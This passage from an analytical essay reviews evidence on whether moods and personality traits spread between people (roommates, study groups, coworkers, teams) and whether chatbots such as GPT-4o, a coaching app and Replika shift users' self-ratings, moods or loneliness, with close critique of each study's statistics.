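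Stavrova and Chopik checked whether unusually high scores had simply returned to normal. They used the average of each person's first three surveys as a steadier starting point, and the results hardly changed. They also found that, across individuals, people who began with low wellbeing changed more than people who began high, the opposite of what we would expect if high scorers merely had further to fall. A single lucky score is therefore an unlikely explanation, though some people may have been in an unusually good period that lasted several years.

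But the decline may have had causes other than contact with an unhappy spouse. As the researchers point out, unhappier people may be more likely to lose their jobs or fall ill, which makes life worse for both partners. An AI companion can't lose a job or fall ill, so some of the causes of a happy spouse's decline may not apply to companion use.

### What could spread through text

Anderson and colleagues' result would be easier to apply to chatbots if researchers knew what caused it. One possible cause is mimicry. People talking face to face unconsciously copy each other's expressions and movements, and copying a smile may make someone feel a little happier. A text-only companion has no face or posture, so most of what people copy in person is missing. A user can still pick up its wording, and a companion with a voice could also pass on its tone.

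Empathy is another possibility, in which one person understands how another feels and comes to share the feeling. Writing can evoke it, as when people cry over a novel. A companion that describes itself as lonely or delighted might affect a user in the same way, though this may depend on whether the user believes it has those feelings or can at least suspend disbelief.

People may also come to share ways of *appraising* events, or judging what the events mean for them. Someone whose roommate treats every bad mark as a disaster may start to do the same. People express appraisals in words, so they pass easily through text, and a chatbot offers one whenever it comments on a user's day. Shared appraisals could also explain why roommates in separate rooms reacted alike, which mimicry during the test could not.

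In *Cognitive Vulnerability to Depression Can Be Contagious*, Haeffel and Hames (2013) followed 103 pairs of first-year students whose university had randomly assigned them to room together. They measured brooding, the habit of dwelling on a low mood and what it implies. For each additional point in a roommate's starting score, a student's own score was 0.17 points higher after three months and 0.16 points higher after six, after allowing for the student's own earlier brooding, symptoms of depression and recent stress.

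A roommate's depressive symptoms did not predict any change in a student's thinking style, so the habit of thinking seems to have spread rather than the mood. Students whose thinking became more negative later had more depressive symptoms. But the evidence is mixed, because a second questionnaire, about how people explain bad events, showed no effect at three months (0.01) and an uncertain one at six (0.12, p = 0.07). The brooding results (p = 0.02 and 0.04) are only moderately persuasive, because the study tested two measures at two follow-ups.

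None of these roommate studies separates the effect of text from that of everything else roommates share, but an experiment on Facebook does. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Facebook's software left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users and negative words for others. Comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

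Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in every thousand. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. Both effects were so small (*d* of about 0.02) that only a very large sample could detect them. An effect of that size moves an average person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 51st.

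The effects on the opposite emotion were even smaller. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words (*d* = 0.008), and people who saw fewer positive posts used slightly more negative words (*d* = 0.001). Kramer and colleagues argue that simple copying can't explain this, since someone who only imitates what they read has no reason to become more positive after seeing fewer negative posts. Reducing positive posts and reducing negative posts also had about equal effects, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that negative emotions spread more easily than positive ones.

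Status updates don't always reflect how people feel. A user who sees fewer cheerful posts may feel just as happy but be more reluctant to post about a holiday. The researchers also used software that classed a post as positive or negative if it contained a single word from a list, which is bound to misclassify some posts. Repeating the study by asking people how they felt would require their cooperation, which the original researchers didn't seek beyond users' acceptance of Facebook's terms. Verma wrote on behalf of the journal, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, that the data collection may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

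The experiment suggests that text alone can shift emotional expression, and AI companions could have a larger effect than the tiny one it found. It changed only part of each user's feed for a week, and the posts weren't addressed to anyone in particular. It didn't include private messages between friends, which are much more like conversations with a companion.

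## Study groups and coworkers

The roommates Anderson and colleagues tested twice did not grow more alike in their Big Five traits, but a study of 25 pairs could easily miss a small change. A much larger experiment at the University of Zurich found some convergence. Shan and Zölitz (2023) randomly assigned students to study groups and measured their traits before and after a term of working together (*Peers Affect Personality Development*).

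### Random study groups in Zurich

The experiment ran every autumn from 2018 to 2022 in an introductory economics course, and most students had just started university. About 42% of the students signed up for a study group. Within each year and type of degree, a lottery sorted them into groups of four. The researchers emailed members each other's contact details and offered each group a $20 voucher for drinks at the university bar. After that, students met as often as they liked.

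Before the course, students answered 15 questions about their Big Five traits and one about how competitive they were. About three months later, just before the final exam, they answered the same questions again.

The lottery rules out selection because a hard-working student was as likely as anyone else to get lazy groupmates. Students' starting scores were no closer to their groupmates' than chance would produce. Shan and Zölitz also used only the groupmates' starting scores, so the results can't reflect a student's influence on the group or a stressful term that changed everyone.

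Shan and Zölitz (2024) later presented results for 1,229 students under the same title. The table shows how much a student's trait changed, in standard deviations, when their groupmates' average for that trait was one standard deviation higher. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Trait | Effect on the student | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.078 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
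| Openness | 0.063 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.056 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Extraversion | 0.010 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Agreeableness | −0.010 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | −0.019 | −0.06 to 0.02 |

Three traits changed and three didn't, but the two groups aren't clearly separated. The intervals for conscientiousness and extraversion overlap, and the difference between those two effects could plausibly be due to chance.

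The effects look tiny partly because the average score of three people varies less than individual scores do. For openness, one standard deviation of the groupmates' average is about 0.6 points on the 7-point scale. In the 2023 analysis, students whose groupmates averaged one point higher on openness scored 0.12 points higher themselves at the end of the three-month term. The corresponding differences were 0.09 points for conscientiousness and 0.11 points for competitiveness.

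These rates are far higher than the 2% or 3% a year that was a generous upper limit for spouses. A student two standard deviations less conscientious than the rest of the group would become more conscientious by a *d* of about 0.18 in a single term. Age may be one reason, since most of the students were between 18 and 22, when personality is still fairly changeable. They had also just met, whereas long-married couples may have already done most of their converging in earlier years.

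The pull also came from three groupmates together, so if each contributed equally, one closed only 3% or 4% of the gap. It isn't obvious whether the figure for one groupmate or for the whole group better suits an AI companion. The companion might count as one acquaintance among many for someone with a busy social life, but have the influence of a whole group for someone who talks to hardly anyone else.

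### How far to trust the Zurich result

When Shan and Zölitz corrected the 2023 data for the imprecision of the short questionnaire, the effects for openness and conscientiousness roughly doubled, to 0.12 and 0.10.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers registered the experiment in 2018 without listing personality as an outcome, which left them some freedom to choose what to analyse. They dealt with this by repeating the experiment with new students in later years, and found similar results.

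They also checked whether one trait in groupmates affected a different trait in the student. The 2024 analysis tested 30 such effects, and four were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce one or two. For example, competitive groupmates seemed to make students less extraverted, by 0.048 standard deviations. There is no obvious reason for this effect, yet the statistical evidence for it is about as strong as the evidence that conscientiousness spreads (p-values of 0.046 and 0.044 after correction for multiple tests). The evidence that openness and competitiveness spread is stronger.

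Students rated themselves, so their self-concept might have changed rather than their personality. Exam results are some evidence of a change in behaviour. Students with more competitive groupmates scored 0.075 standard deviations higher, and those with more conscientious groupmates 0.052 higher, though the second result is borderline (p = 0.056). But a well-prepared groupmate can raise someone's marks just by explaining the material. Self-ratings could also understate the change, because a student surrounded by hard workers may feel lazy by comparison.

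Some of the effects may last. In the summers of 2021 and 2022, Shan and Zölitz contacted 748 students from the first four years again, and 487 replied. The effect of having competitive groupmates was 0.116 points on the 10-point scale at the end of the course and 0.154 at the follow-up. The effect for conscientiousness went from 0.147 to 0.125 points on the 7-point scale, and the effect for openness dropped from 0.162 to 0.047.

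The University of Zurich press release *Your Best Friend's Personality Can Shape Your Own* reports that the effects on conscientiousness and competitiveness persisted for up to four years. The evidence is reasonably good for competitiveness (p = 0.018) and weak for conscientiousness (p = 0.097). Going by the survey dates, students answered between half a year and three and a half years after the course. Some were probably still friends with their groupmates, so the effect may have lasted because they stayed in contact.

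### Why only some traits spread

Shan and Zölitz suggest that students picked up the traits that help at university. Conscientious and competitive students got better grades, while extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism made no clear difference. If so, the change would be partly deliberate, as it is when people use a coaching app to work on a trait. Openness fits this explanation poorly, because it spread about as much as conscientiousness. Yet it had at best a weak link with grades in the 2023 analysis, and the 2024 presentation treats it as harmful to students.

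If the explanation is broadly right, users would adopt a companion's traits mainly when they have some reason to want them. Agreeableness and neuroticism did not spread in Zurich, so a warm, calm companion may not make people more agreeable or less neurotic. More contact may not make traits spread either, since groups with extraverted members socialised more often but their members did not become more extraverted.

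Groupmates could apparently still make a student feel calmer without making them a calmer person in general. Students with more conscientious groupmates were slightly less anxious at the end of term, by 0.075 standard deviations. Ulf Zölitz attributes this to conscientious students getting their groups to study together more, which reduced stress.

*Gritty peers* (Adamopoulou, Cao and Kaya, 2026) offers some evidence that work-related traits spread among pupils in American schools. It compared year groups within the same schools, because parents may choose a school for its pupils but can hardly choose a particular year group. Pupils in year groups with more grit, or perseverance, rated their own grit higher a year later. About 15 years after high school, they also earned 4.2% more for each standard deviation increase in their peers' grit.

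The survey had no grit questionnaire, so Adamopoulou and colleagues built a measure of grit from seven other questions. Three of these are about tiredness, poor concentration and trouble getting started, which are also signs of low mood. The researchers controlled for depression, but their measure may still capture more than grit.

### Do people grow like their jobs?

Adults spend far more time at work than these students spent in study groups, and people in the same occupation have slightly similar personalities. In *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025) tried to explain why, using the German household survey that also supplied much of the evidence on couples. They followed up to 11,607 people over four-year periods and 6,150 over the twelve years from 2005 to 2017.

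The researchers compared people in pairs and measured personality distance by adding up the differences between their answers to the 15 Big Five questions. The total can range from 0 to 90, and the average pair differed by about 23 points. Occupational distance ranges from 0 to 4. Two doctors score 0, a doctor and a pharmacologist score 2, and a doctor and a gardener score 4.

People in the same occupation might be alike because similar people join it. Rossetti and colleagues found a slight tendency for people with similar personalities to enter similar new occupations. For every 10 points of personality distance between two people in 2005, the occupations they joined by 2009 were 0.015 steps further apart.

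People in the same occupation might also be alike because those who don't fit in leave. Between 2005 and 2009, people who stayed in an occupation differed by an average of 22.85 points from one another and 22.90 points from those who left. Over twelve years the figures were 22.68 and 22.90, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers report very small p-values for these differences, but their test understated the uncertainty because it treated more than a million pairs as independent when they were drawn from fewer than 11,000 people.

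People who stay in the same occupation might grow more alike. After allowing for how different two people were in 2005, Rossetti and colleagues estimated that those who stayed in the same occupation were 0.45 points closer in 2009 than those in unrelated occupations, or about 2% of the average distance. Over twelve years the estimate was 0.33 points, so the effect doesn't seem to have grown with time.

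Even this small effect may not be convergence. In 2005, people in the same occupation were already about 0.60 points closer than the average pair. Suppose nobody converged and this difference stayed at 0.60. Because the questionnaire is imprecise and people change for their own reasons, each point of distance in 2005 predicted only 0.37 points in 2009. In the statistical model, the starting similarity would therefore account for only 0.37 × 0.60, or 0.22 points, and the remaining 0.38 points would wrongly appear as an effect of occupation.

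The same rough calculation is possible for each period:

| Period | Estimated effect of sharing an occupation | Expected with no convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 2009–2013 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2013–2017 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 2005–2017 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Only the 2009–2013 estimate clearly exceeds what would appear anyway. The calculation is approximate because the starting distances include people who later changed occupation, but it provides little evidence that people become more like others in their occupation.

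If there is real convergence, colleagues probably aren't the main cause. Rossetti et al. matched people by occupation, not workplace, and two nurses from a national survey have almost certainly never met. Shared tasks are a more likely cause. Years of checking figures could make two accountants more careful even if they work in different cities, and similar training or hours could have a similar effect. Similarly, what users do in conversations with an AI companion, such as planning the week or rehearsing a difficult phone call, might matter much more than the companion's character.

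Studying newly hired staff is a better way to test how a workplace changes people, because researchers can measure them soon after they arrive. *Maintaining Fit, Adapting Quickly, or Changing Little* used three rounds of questionnaires to track how well the personalities of 1,014 newcomers to a large public administration fit the organisation. It sorted them into people who kept a good fit, people who adapted quickly, and a misaligned group who changed little. If companion users vary as much as these employees, a small average effect could hide a larger effect on some users.

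The three groups also differed in commitment to the organisation, exhaustion and depressive symptoms. Poor fit might wear people out, or people who are already worn out might find it harder to fit in. Some of the quick adapters may also have had unusual scores on the first questionnaire that returned to normal by the second.

### Moods in teams

Moods can pass between coworkers in a single meeting. In an experiment published in 2002, Sigal Barsade, then at Yale, randomly assigned 94 business students to 29 small groups. Each group acted as a salary committee and had 30 minutes to divide a limited sum of bonus money. One member of every group was secretly a drama student Barsade had trained to act cheerful and energetic, calm and warm, hostile and irritable, or depressed and sluggish. He always spoke first and gave the same opening speech word for word.

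The other members' moods improved by an average of 0.41 points on a 9-point scale when the actor was pleasant and worsened by 0.26 when he was unpleasant. The difference between the two conditions is a *d* of about 0.65. Observers who watched videos of the participants, without seeing the actor, found a difference of about 0.8. Pleasant and unpleasant moods spread about equally, as positive and negative posts did in the Facebook experiment.

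The participants may have reacted to how the actor treated them more than they caught his mood, since half an hour of negotiating with a hostile stranger would annoy most people. A friendly companion could lift a user's mood in either way. It is less clear that a companion could do this through text, because Barsade trained the actor to vary his face, voice and posture while keeping the content of his remarks constant, although he had to improvise after his speech.

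Power might matter here too, but the evidence conflicts. Barsade describes an earlier laboratory experiment on pairs in which the person in charge caught the subordinate's mood more than the subordinate caught theirs. Anderson and colleagues found the opposite. Perhaps people in charge pay attention to how their subordinates feel, at least during an experiment.

Totterdell's studies of real teams are consistent with Barsade's findings from groups of near-strangers. Totterdell and colleagues found that the moods of nurses and accountants rose and fell with their teammates' moods, even after allowing for shared problems at work. Totterdell later found the same in professional cricket teams, after allowing for how the match was going. The link was stronger in people who were older, happier and more committed to the team. However, these studies compared teammates' moods at the same time, so they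 can't show who influenced whom or rule out unmeasured shared pressures.

Fox (2023), in a dissertation at Portland State University, combined 30 years of research on emotional contagion between pairs of people in workplaces. Fox found that positive, negative and affiliative emotions (those that express friendliness or closeness) are all contagious, but notes a lack of research tracking the spread of negative emotions as it happens. This gap matters for AI companions because one worry is that a user and a chatbot might make each other more negative over a long conversation.

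Someone can also affect other people's moods without passing on their own. *The Way You Make Me Feel* analysed 48 work groups and found that, after allowing for contagion, some people consistently made others feel better or worse. These effects accounted for 10% of the variation in group members' positive feelings and 23% of the variation in their negative ones, while members' own usual moods accounted for 31% and 19%. Conscientious groupmates in Zurich may have reduced anxiety in this way. An AI companion could do the same whether or not it has moods of its own, and a tactless one could consistently make a user feel worse.

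### Minutes for moods, months for traits

In Barsade's experiment, an actor shifted strangers' moods by more than half a standard deviation within half an hour. In Zurich, having groupmates who averaged one standard deviation higher on a trait shifted a student's own score by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three months. Twelve years in the same occupation may not have made people's traits any more alike.

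Barsade measured mood only up to the end of the exercise, so the effect could have worn off within hours, whereas the effect of competitive groupmates was still detectable in follow-ups of up to three and a half years. These studies also don't show that repeated good moods add up to a calmer temperament, since neuroticism didn't spread among students who worked together for a term. A questionnaire that companion users fill in minutes after a chat could therefore record a large change in mood that is very weak evidence about their traits.

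## Chatbots that moved users' reported traits

In the studies described so far, the influence came from other people. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could have a similar effect. After participants talked to GPT-4o about their own lives for a few minutes, their answers to a questionnaire about themselves were slightly closer to the model's answers to the same questionnaire.

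### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

The experiment involved 92 American adults with an average age of 39. They first rated how well 20 traits described them, using sliders from 0 to 100. Twelve of the traits were flattering, such as cheerful and loyal, and eight were unflattering, such as cranky and stingy.

Li and colleagues then randomly assigned half of the participants to chat about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half to chat about impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Participants chatted by text for nine minutes on average, then rated themselves on the same 20 traits again.

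The researchers had GPT-4o complete the questionnaire 100 times, without giving it a particular personality, and averaged its answers. To measure how far each participant was from the model, they added up the differences on all 20 traits, counting the full length of a slider as 1.

In the personal group, the average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832 (*d* of about 0.22). Averaged over the 20 traits, the drop was about 1.8 points per trait on a 100-point slider, from 20.9 to 19.2. In the impersonal group, the average distance fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or 0.8 points per trait, but that drop was not statistically significant.

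Li and colleagues also report a *d* of 0.51 for both groups together. This is the average change divided by the spread of the changes, not the spread of the distances, so it reflects the consistency of the change more than its size. Participants' ratings moved by an average of 7.8 points per trait between the two questionnaires, counting moves in any direction, but the net movement toward the model was only about 1.3 points.

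People who took more turns in the conversation moved closer to the model (a correlation of 0.25). But participants could stop after five minutes, so those who stayed longer may have enjoyed it more or been more open to influence. In the personal group, 72% said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves, which could mean that the influence was too subtle to notice or that there was none.

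Participants in the personal group also became more alike. The average distance between two of them fell from 5.319 to 5.065, which is again a distance of about 1.3 points per trait. Li and colleagues tested this on all 1,035 possible pairs as if the pairs were independent, but each of the 46 participants appears in 45 pairs, so one person who answered oddly the first time would affect 45 comparisons. With 46 independent comparisons, an effect of the same size would have a p-value of about 0.04, compared with the reported value of below 0.001.

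### Convergence or a better mood?

GPT-4o's answers describe a personality almost anyone would like to have, with scores of 87 for trustworthy, 79 for cheerful and 9 for jealous. Anything that made participants feel better about themselves would therefore make their self-ratings more like the model's, even if its personality had no influence on them.

The choice of topics makes this a serious problem. The personal list asked people about their proudest accomplishment, their most treasured memory and what they were most grateful for. Answering such questions for nine minutes, even in a diary, could put someone in a good mood, while a chat about gardening tips probably would not. Li and colleagues did not measure mood, but they found that people who moved closer to the model enjoyed the conversation more. They attribute this partly to a sense of shared reality with the chatbot, though a good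 mood could also explain both the shift and the enjoyment.

The two explanations make different predictions for traits on which participants began with better scores than the model. A better mood should raise these scores further, whereas convergence should lower them. There were only four traits on which participants clearly began ahead, shown in the lower half of this table of average ratings:

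| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-tempered | 14.8 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

Participants rated themselves slightly more generous and organised, which fits a better mood, but slightly less affectionate and loyal, which fits convergence. The large changes were all on traits where both explanations predict a change in the same direction. Ratings fell on all eight unflattering traits, by 3.8 points on average, while ratings on the flattering traits rose by only 1.1 points on average.

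The falls on the unflattering traits are also somewhat larger than simple convergence would produce. They add up to about 31 points, but participants' total distance from the model across all 20 traits shrank by only 25. If everyone had only moved toward the model's scores, that distance should have shrunk by at least 31 points. So some participants probably moved past the model's scores or away from them, though random variation in their ratings could explain part of the mismatch.

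On average, participants' ratings of the chatbot's traits correlated at 0.95 with the model's own answers, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that people perceived its personality accurately. But participants' ratings of *themselves* before the chat already correlated with the model's answers at about 0.93, because people and the model both give high scores to good traits and low scores to bad ones. So someone who had never used the chatbot could probably have described it almost as well by imagining a pleasant person. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have aligned with a general stereotype of AI rather than with this model.

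A model's questionnaire answers may also not reflect how it comes across in conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven language models to act as people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The models' self-ratings stayed stable over 18 turns, but observers saw the personas fade. This mismatch matters less for GPT-4o's default manner than for an assigned character, but it is another reason to prefer independent raters over self-ratings.

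Li and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Only about a dozen of the 1,919 conversation turns mentioned any of the 20 traits, so the chatbot can't have changed many ratings by directly telling people what they were like. One of the personal topics was the participant's most unique personality trait, but leaving out the three people who discussed it didn't change the results.

They also found no clear link between the initial gap between a user and the model and how much that gap shrank. They take this as a sign that alignment doesn't require a large initial gap. But if everyone closed the same fraction of their gap, people with larger gaps would move further. If that fraction were about 6%, the average across both groups, the correlation should be about 0.19. The observed correlation of 0.11 is compatible with both 0.19 and zero, so the sample is too small to test this prediction.

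### Answering the same questions twice

Participants' ratings might have moved closer to the model's because they answered the questionnaire twice. Suppose a woman thinks of herself as about 60 out of 100 for charm but is unsure how to use the slider, so her first answer could fall between 45 and 75. By the second time, she has settled on a way of answering, and her rating falls between 55 and 65. GPT-4o's score for charm was 65.5. If every answer in each range is equally likely, her average distance from the model falls from 8.5 points to 5.5, although her view of herself hasn't changed.

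Researchers have argued about this problem in studies of conversations between people. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*, Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024) put people in groups of four and had each person talk to each of the others in turn. Afterwards, partners described their own traits more similarly than before, and the more a pair aligned, the more they enjoyed talking and wanted to talk again. Li and colleagues modelled their experiment on this one.

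Izuma and Kakinuma (2025), in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, pointed out that the study had no group that rated themselves repeatedly without talking. They asked people to rate themselves on the same 60 traits several times, with about ten minutes of arithmetic between ratings instead of conversation. The participants' ratings still converged. Izuma and Kakinuma even found convergence between one person's self-ratings and another person's ratings of how good or bad each trait was, which can't reflect any influence on self-concept.

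Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025), in *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, then recruited 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation in between. These people also became more alike, but less so than people who had talked. The difference was *d* = 0.28 after one conversation and 0.54 when all the conversations were included. Because they recruited this group after the original experiment instead of randomly assigning people to talk or not, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the results make it fairly likely that conversation between people has some effect of its own.

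Li and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. They argue that answering twice can't explain their result because the personal group aligned significantly with the model and the impersonal group didn't. But the impersonal group moved in the same direction, and its change has a p-value of about 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons. If the impersonal group changed only because people answered twice, the same effect would account for nearly half of the personal group's change. The remaining difference is about one point per trait.

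The statistical evidence for that difference is modest. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.026 after adjusting for the number of turns, which participants partly chose themselves once they had a topic. A rough comparison without that adjustment gives a p-value of about 0.06. Talking about their own lives might also make people's later self-ratings less random, because they have just been thinking about what they are like. The researchers could test this by having another group write about the same personal questions without a chatbot.

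### Does the shift last?

Li and colleagues describe the alignment as a short-term shift, and they did not contact participants again. They suggest that repeated conversations might add up to a lasting change, because some studies of conversations between people have found that shifts in self-concept carry over to later occasions.

If the effect is real, it must either fade between conversations or get much smaller with repetition. The personal group closed about 8.5% of the gap in one conversation. If every conversation did the same and nothing wore off, someone who chatted daily would close half of the gap in eight days and more than 90% in a month, and regular ChatGPT users would all describe themselves in almost the same way.

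An experiment on people's values, such as how much they care about achievement or tradition, suggests that these shifts can fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed text that the same models had helped produce. The researchers told the chatbots not to promote any values or recommend a decision.

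Right after the chat, participants put more weight on personal goals, especially achievement and power, than the control group did (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). After they wrote advice on another dilemma without a chatbot, the difference almost disappeared. The experiment measured values rather than traits, and values may be easier to shift for a few minutes when people have just been weighing them up. But unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, it had a control group and a second measurement. Participants' values also shifted in the same direction without detectably converging.

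### A chatbot designed to change traits

Better evidence that a chatbot can help change traits comes from an app built for that purpose. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of PEACH, a smartphone coach, with 1,523 adults. Each participant chose a Big Five trait to increase or decrease. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, which describes the same trial, the most popular goals were to become less prone to negative emotions (26.7%), more conscientious (26.1%) and more extraverted (24.6%).

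For three months, participants chatted twice a day with a chatbot that sent prepared messages and, unlike GPT-4o, couldn't hold an open-ended conversation. It gave them information, feedback and small tasks to try in daily life. For example, someone who wanted to be more extraverted might start a conversation with a stranger and then think about how it went. The app was designed to make people aware of the gap between how they were and how they wanted to be, and then have them practise new behaviour.

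People who wanted to increase a trait reported an increase of *d* = 0.52, and those who wanted to decrease one reported a decrease of 0.58. Friends, relatives and partners reported an increase of 0.35 in the first group, but the decrease of 0.22 they reported in the second was not statistically significant. *Personality app*, a University of Zurich news release about the trial, suggests this is because most people in the second group wanted to become less emotionally vulnerable, which is harder to see from outside.

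The observers' ratings are the main reason to think that more changed than how participants saw themselves. However, the observers may have known what the participant was working on and looked for signs of it. Even so, they estimated increases to be about a third smaller than the participants did, which suggests that self-reports alone would exaggerate the change.

The trial was large, but its comparison group waited only one month before getting the app, so the last two months had no comparison group. In the first month, participants using the app reported more change than those waiting. The three-month figures only measure change since the start of the coaching, and part of that change might have happened anyway, especially if people chose traits on which they had just scored unusually low or high.

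Wanting to change may also produce some change by itself. In two 16-week experiments, *Volitional personality trait change* found that people who wanted to increase a Big Five trait tended to report increases in it and in related daily behaviour. Of the two programmes tested, only the one that taught people to make specific plans for when and how they would act gave any extra benefit. This suggests that what a coach gets people to do matters, and that regular encouragement may not be enough.

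The changes in the PEACH trial were still present three months after the coaching ended, in both self-reports and observers' ratings. They lasted much longer than any shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, though according to the University of Zurich release, more evidence is needed on whether such changes are permanent. *Personality change through a digital coaching intervention*, a later analysis of 552 of the participants, found that some parts of each trait changed more than others. A higher conscientiousness score may therefore mean that someone has become tidier but not more reliable.

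*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, a smaller trial, combined an app with sessions with a human coach for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy older adults. After 12 weeks, the coached group's conscientiousness had risen by a *d* of 0.93, with no effect on neuroticism, depression or anxiety. Those would probably have improved too if coaching merely made people rate themselves better on everything, as in the halo bias found in couples. But only 44 people completed the trial, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, and participants knew which trait they were supposed to improve.

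### Therapy as a benchmark

Psychotherapy shows how much traits change when a trained person works on someone's problems for months. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017) combined 207 studies, most of them of clinical treatment, and found an average change of *d* = 0.37 over about 24 weeks. Experiments gave similar results to studies without a control group, and the changes persisted at follow-up. *Personality Change*, from the textbook publisher W. W. Norton, notes that the marked improvements were in emotional stability and extraversion.

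The type of therapy made little difference to how much people changed. Patients with anxiety disorders changed the most and those in treatment for substance use the least. Some of the improvement in neuroticism may be recovery from an episode of anxiety, since people score high on questions about worry during an episode. The PEACH figures are somewhat larger than the average for therapy, but this doesn't mean the app works better, because Stieger and colleagues counted only the trait that each participant had chosen to change.

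By comparison, the average change in Li and colleagues' personal group was tiny. Participants' ratings of a typical trait had a standard deviation of about 24 points, so a change of 1.8 points is a *d* of about 0.07 per trait, without subtracting any effect of mood or repeated answering. The random study groups in Zurich also produced effects of less than 0.1 for each standard deviation of difference in groupmates' traits, but those effects came from a full term of contact, and some were detectable years later.

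Research on therapy also shows that comparing users with non-users can be misleading. Another review, cited by W. W. Norton, linked being in therapy to *increases* in neuroticism and depression and a fall in conscientiousness. Therapy may harm some people, but people also tend to seek it when their lives are getting worse.

### Predictions about AI and personality

In *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, University of New Hampshire psychologist Mayer (2025) predicts that AI use will change much more than self-concept, including people's emotional responses and motives. Mayer also predicts that workers who leave tasks to AI will gradually lose mental skills even as their output improves. Mayer draws on studies of earlier technologies and of how people use AI, but does not test these predictions.

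Mayer expects some people to use AI as a coach and others to use it for company, and proposes that psychologists classify these uses and relate each to measures of personality. The PEACH trial gives some support to the idea of AI as a coach, at least for people who have chosen what to change. Mayer's concern about companions is that they might displace friends. A nine-minute conversation is too short to show whether that happens.

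## Randomised trials of chatbot use lasting weeks

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, or to stop using one, for two to five weeks. That is long enough to see whether a better mood outlasts the conversation and whether people start seeing their friends less. Most of these trials measured loneliness, mood and social life, so they provide less evidence about personality.

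### Voice, topic and time

The best-known trial, from MIT and OpenAI, is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

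The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that interferes with the rest of someone's life. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on any of these. Small effects are still possible. With about 327 people using each kind of voice, a simple comparison between two voices would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.22, and would usually miss one of *d* = 0.1.

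The finding that attracted most attention was that people who talked to the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The links were weak. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the coefficients were no larger than 0.06.

This result is only a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned how people talked and what about, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Suppose a woman's boyfriend leaves her in the second week. She feels lonely, stops going out and spends an hour a night with the chatbot. In the data she looks like someone the chatbot made lonely. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the first day wouldn't help, because the break-up came later. To learn what the extra time does,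 researchers would have to assign it at random too.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all nine groups over the four weeks. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, in the control group, playing *New York Times* word games. The 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week, which the researchers verified with time-stamped screenshots.

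The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging), or in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its *d* was about 0.45 or more. The result rules out a dramatic effect of three weeks with Replika, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

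Replika users did report a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, by about half a point on a 5-point scale, but the difference was gone by the end of the trial. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions only asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and some may have had Replika in mind.

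The researchers also asked how human-like the chatbot seemed, for example whether it could feel pain or was conscious of itself. People who saw Replika as more human-like reported a larger effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), mostly a positive one. People who wanted company more at the start were also more likely to see it as human-like. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the more someone treats a chatbot as having a mind, the more it affects their social life.

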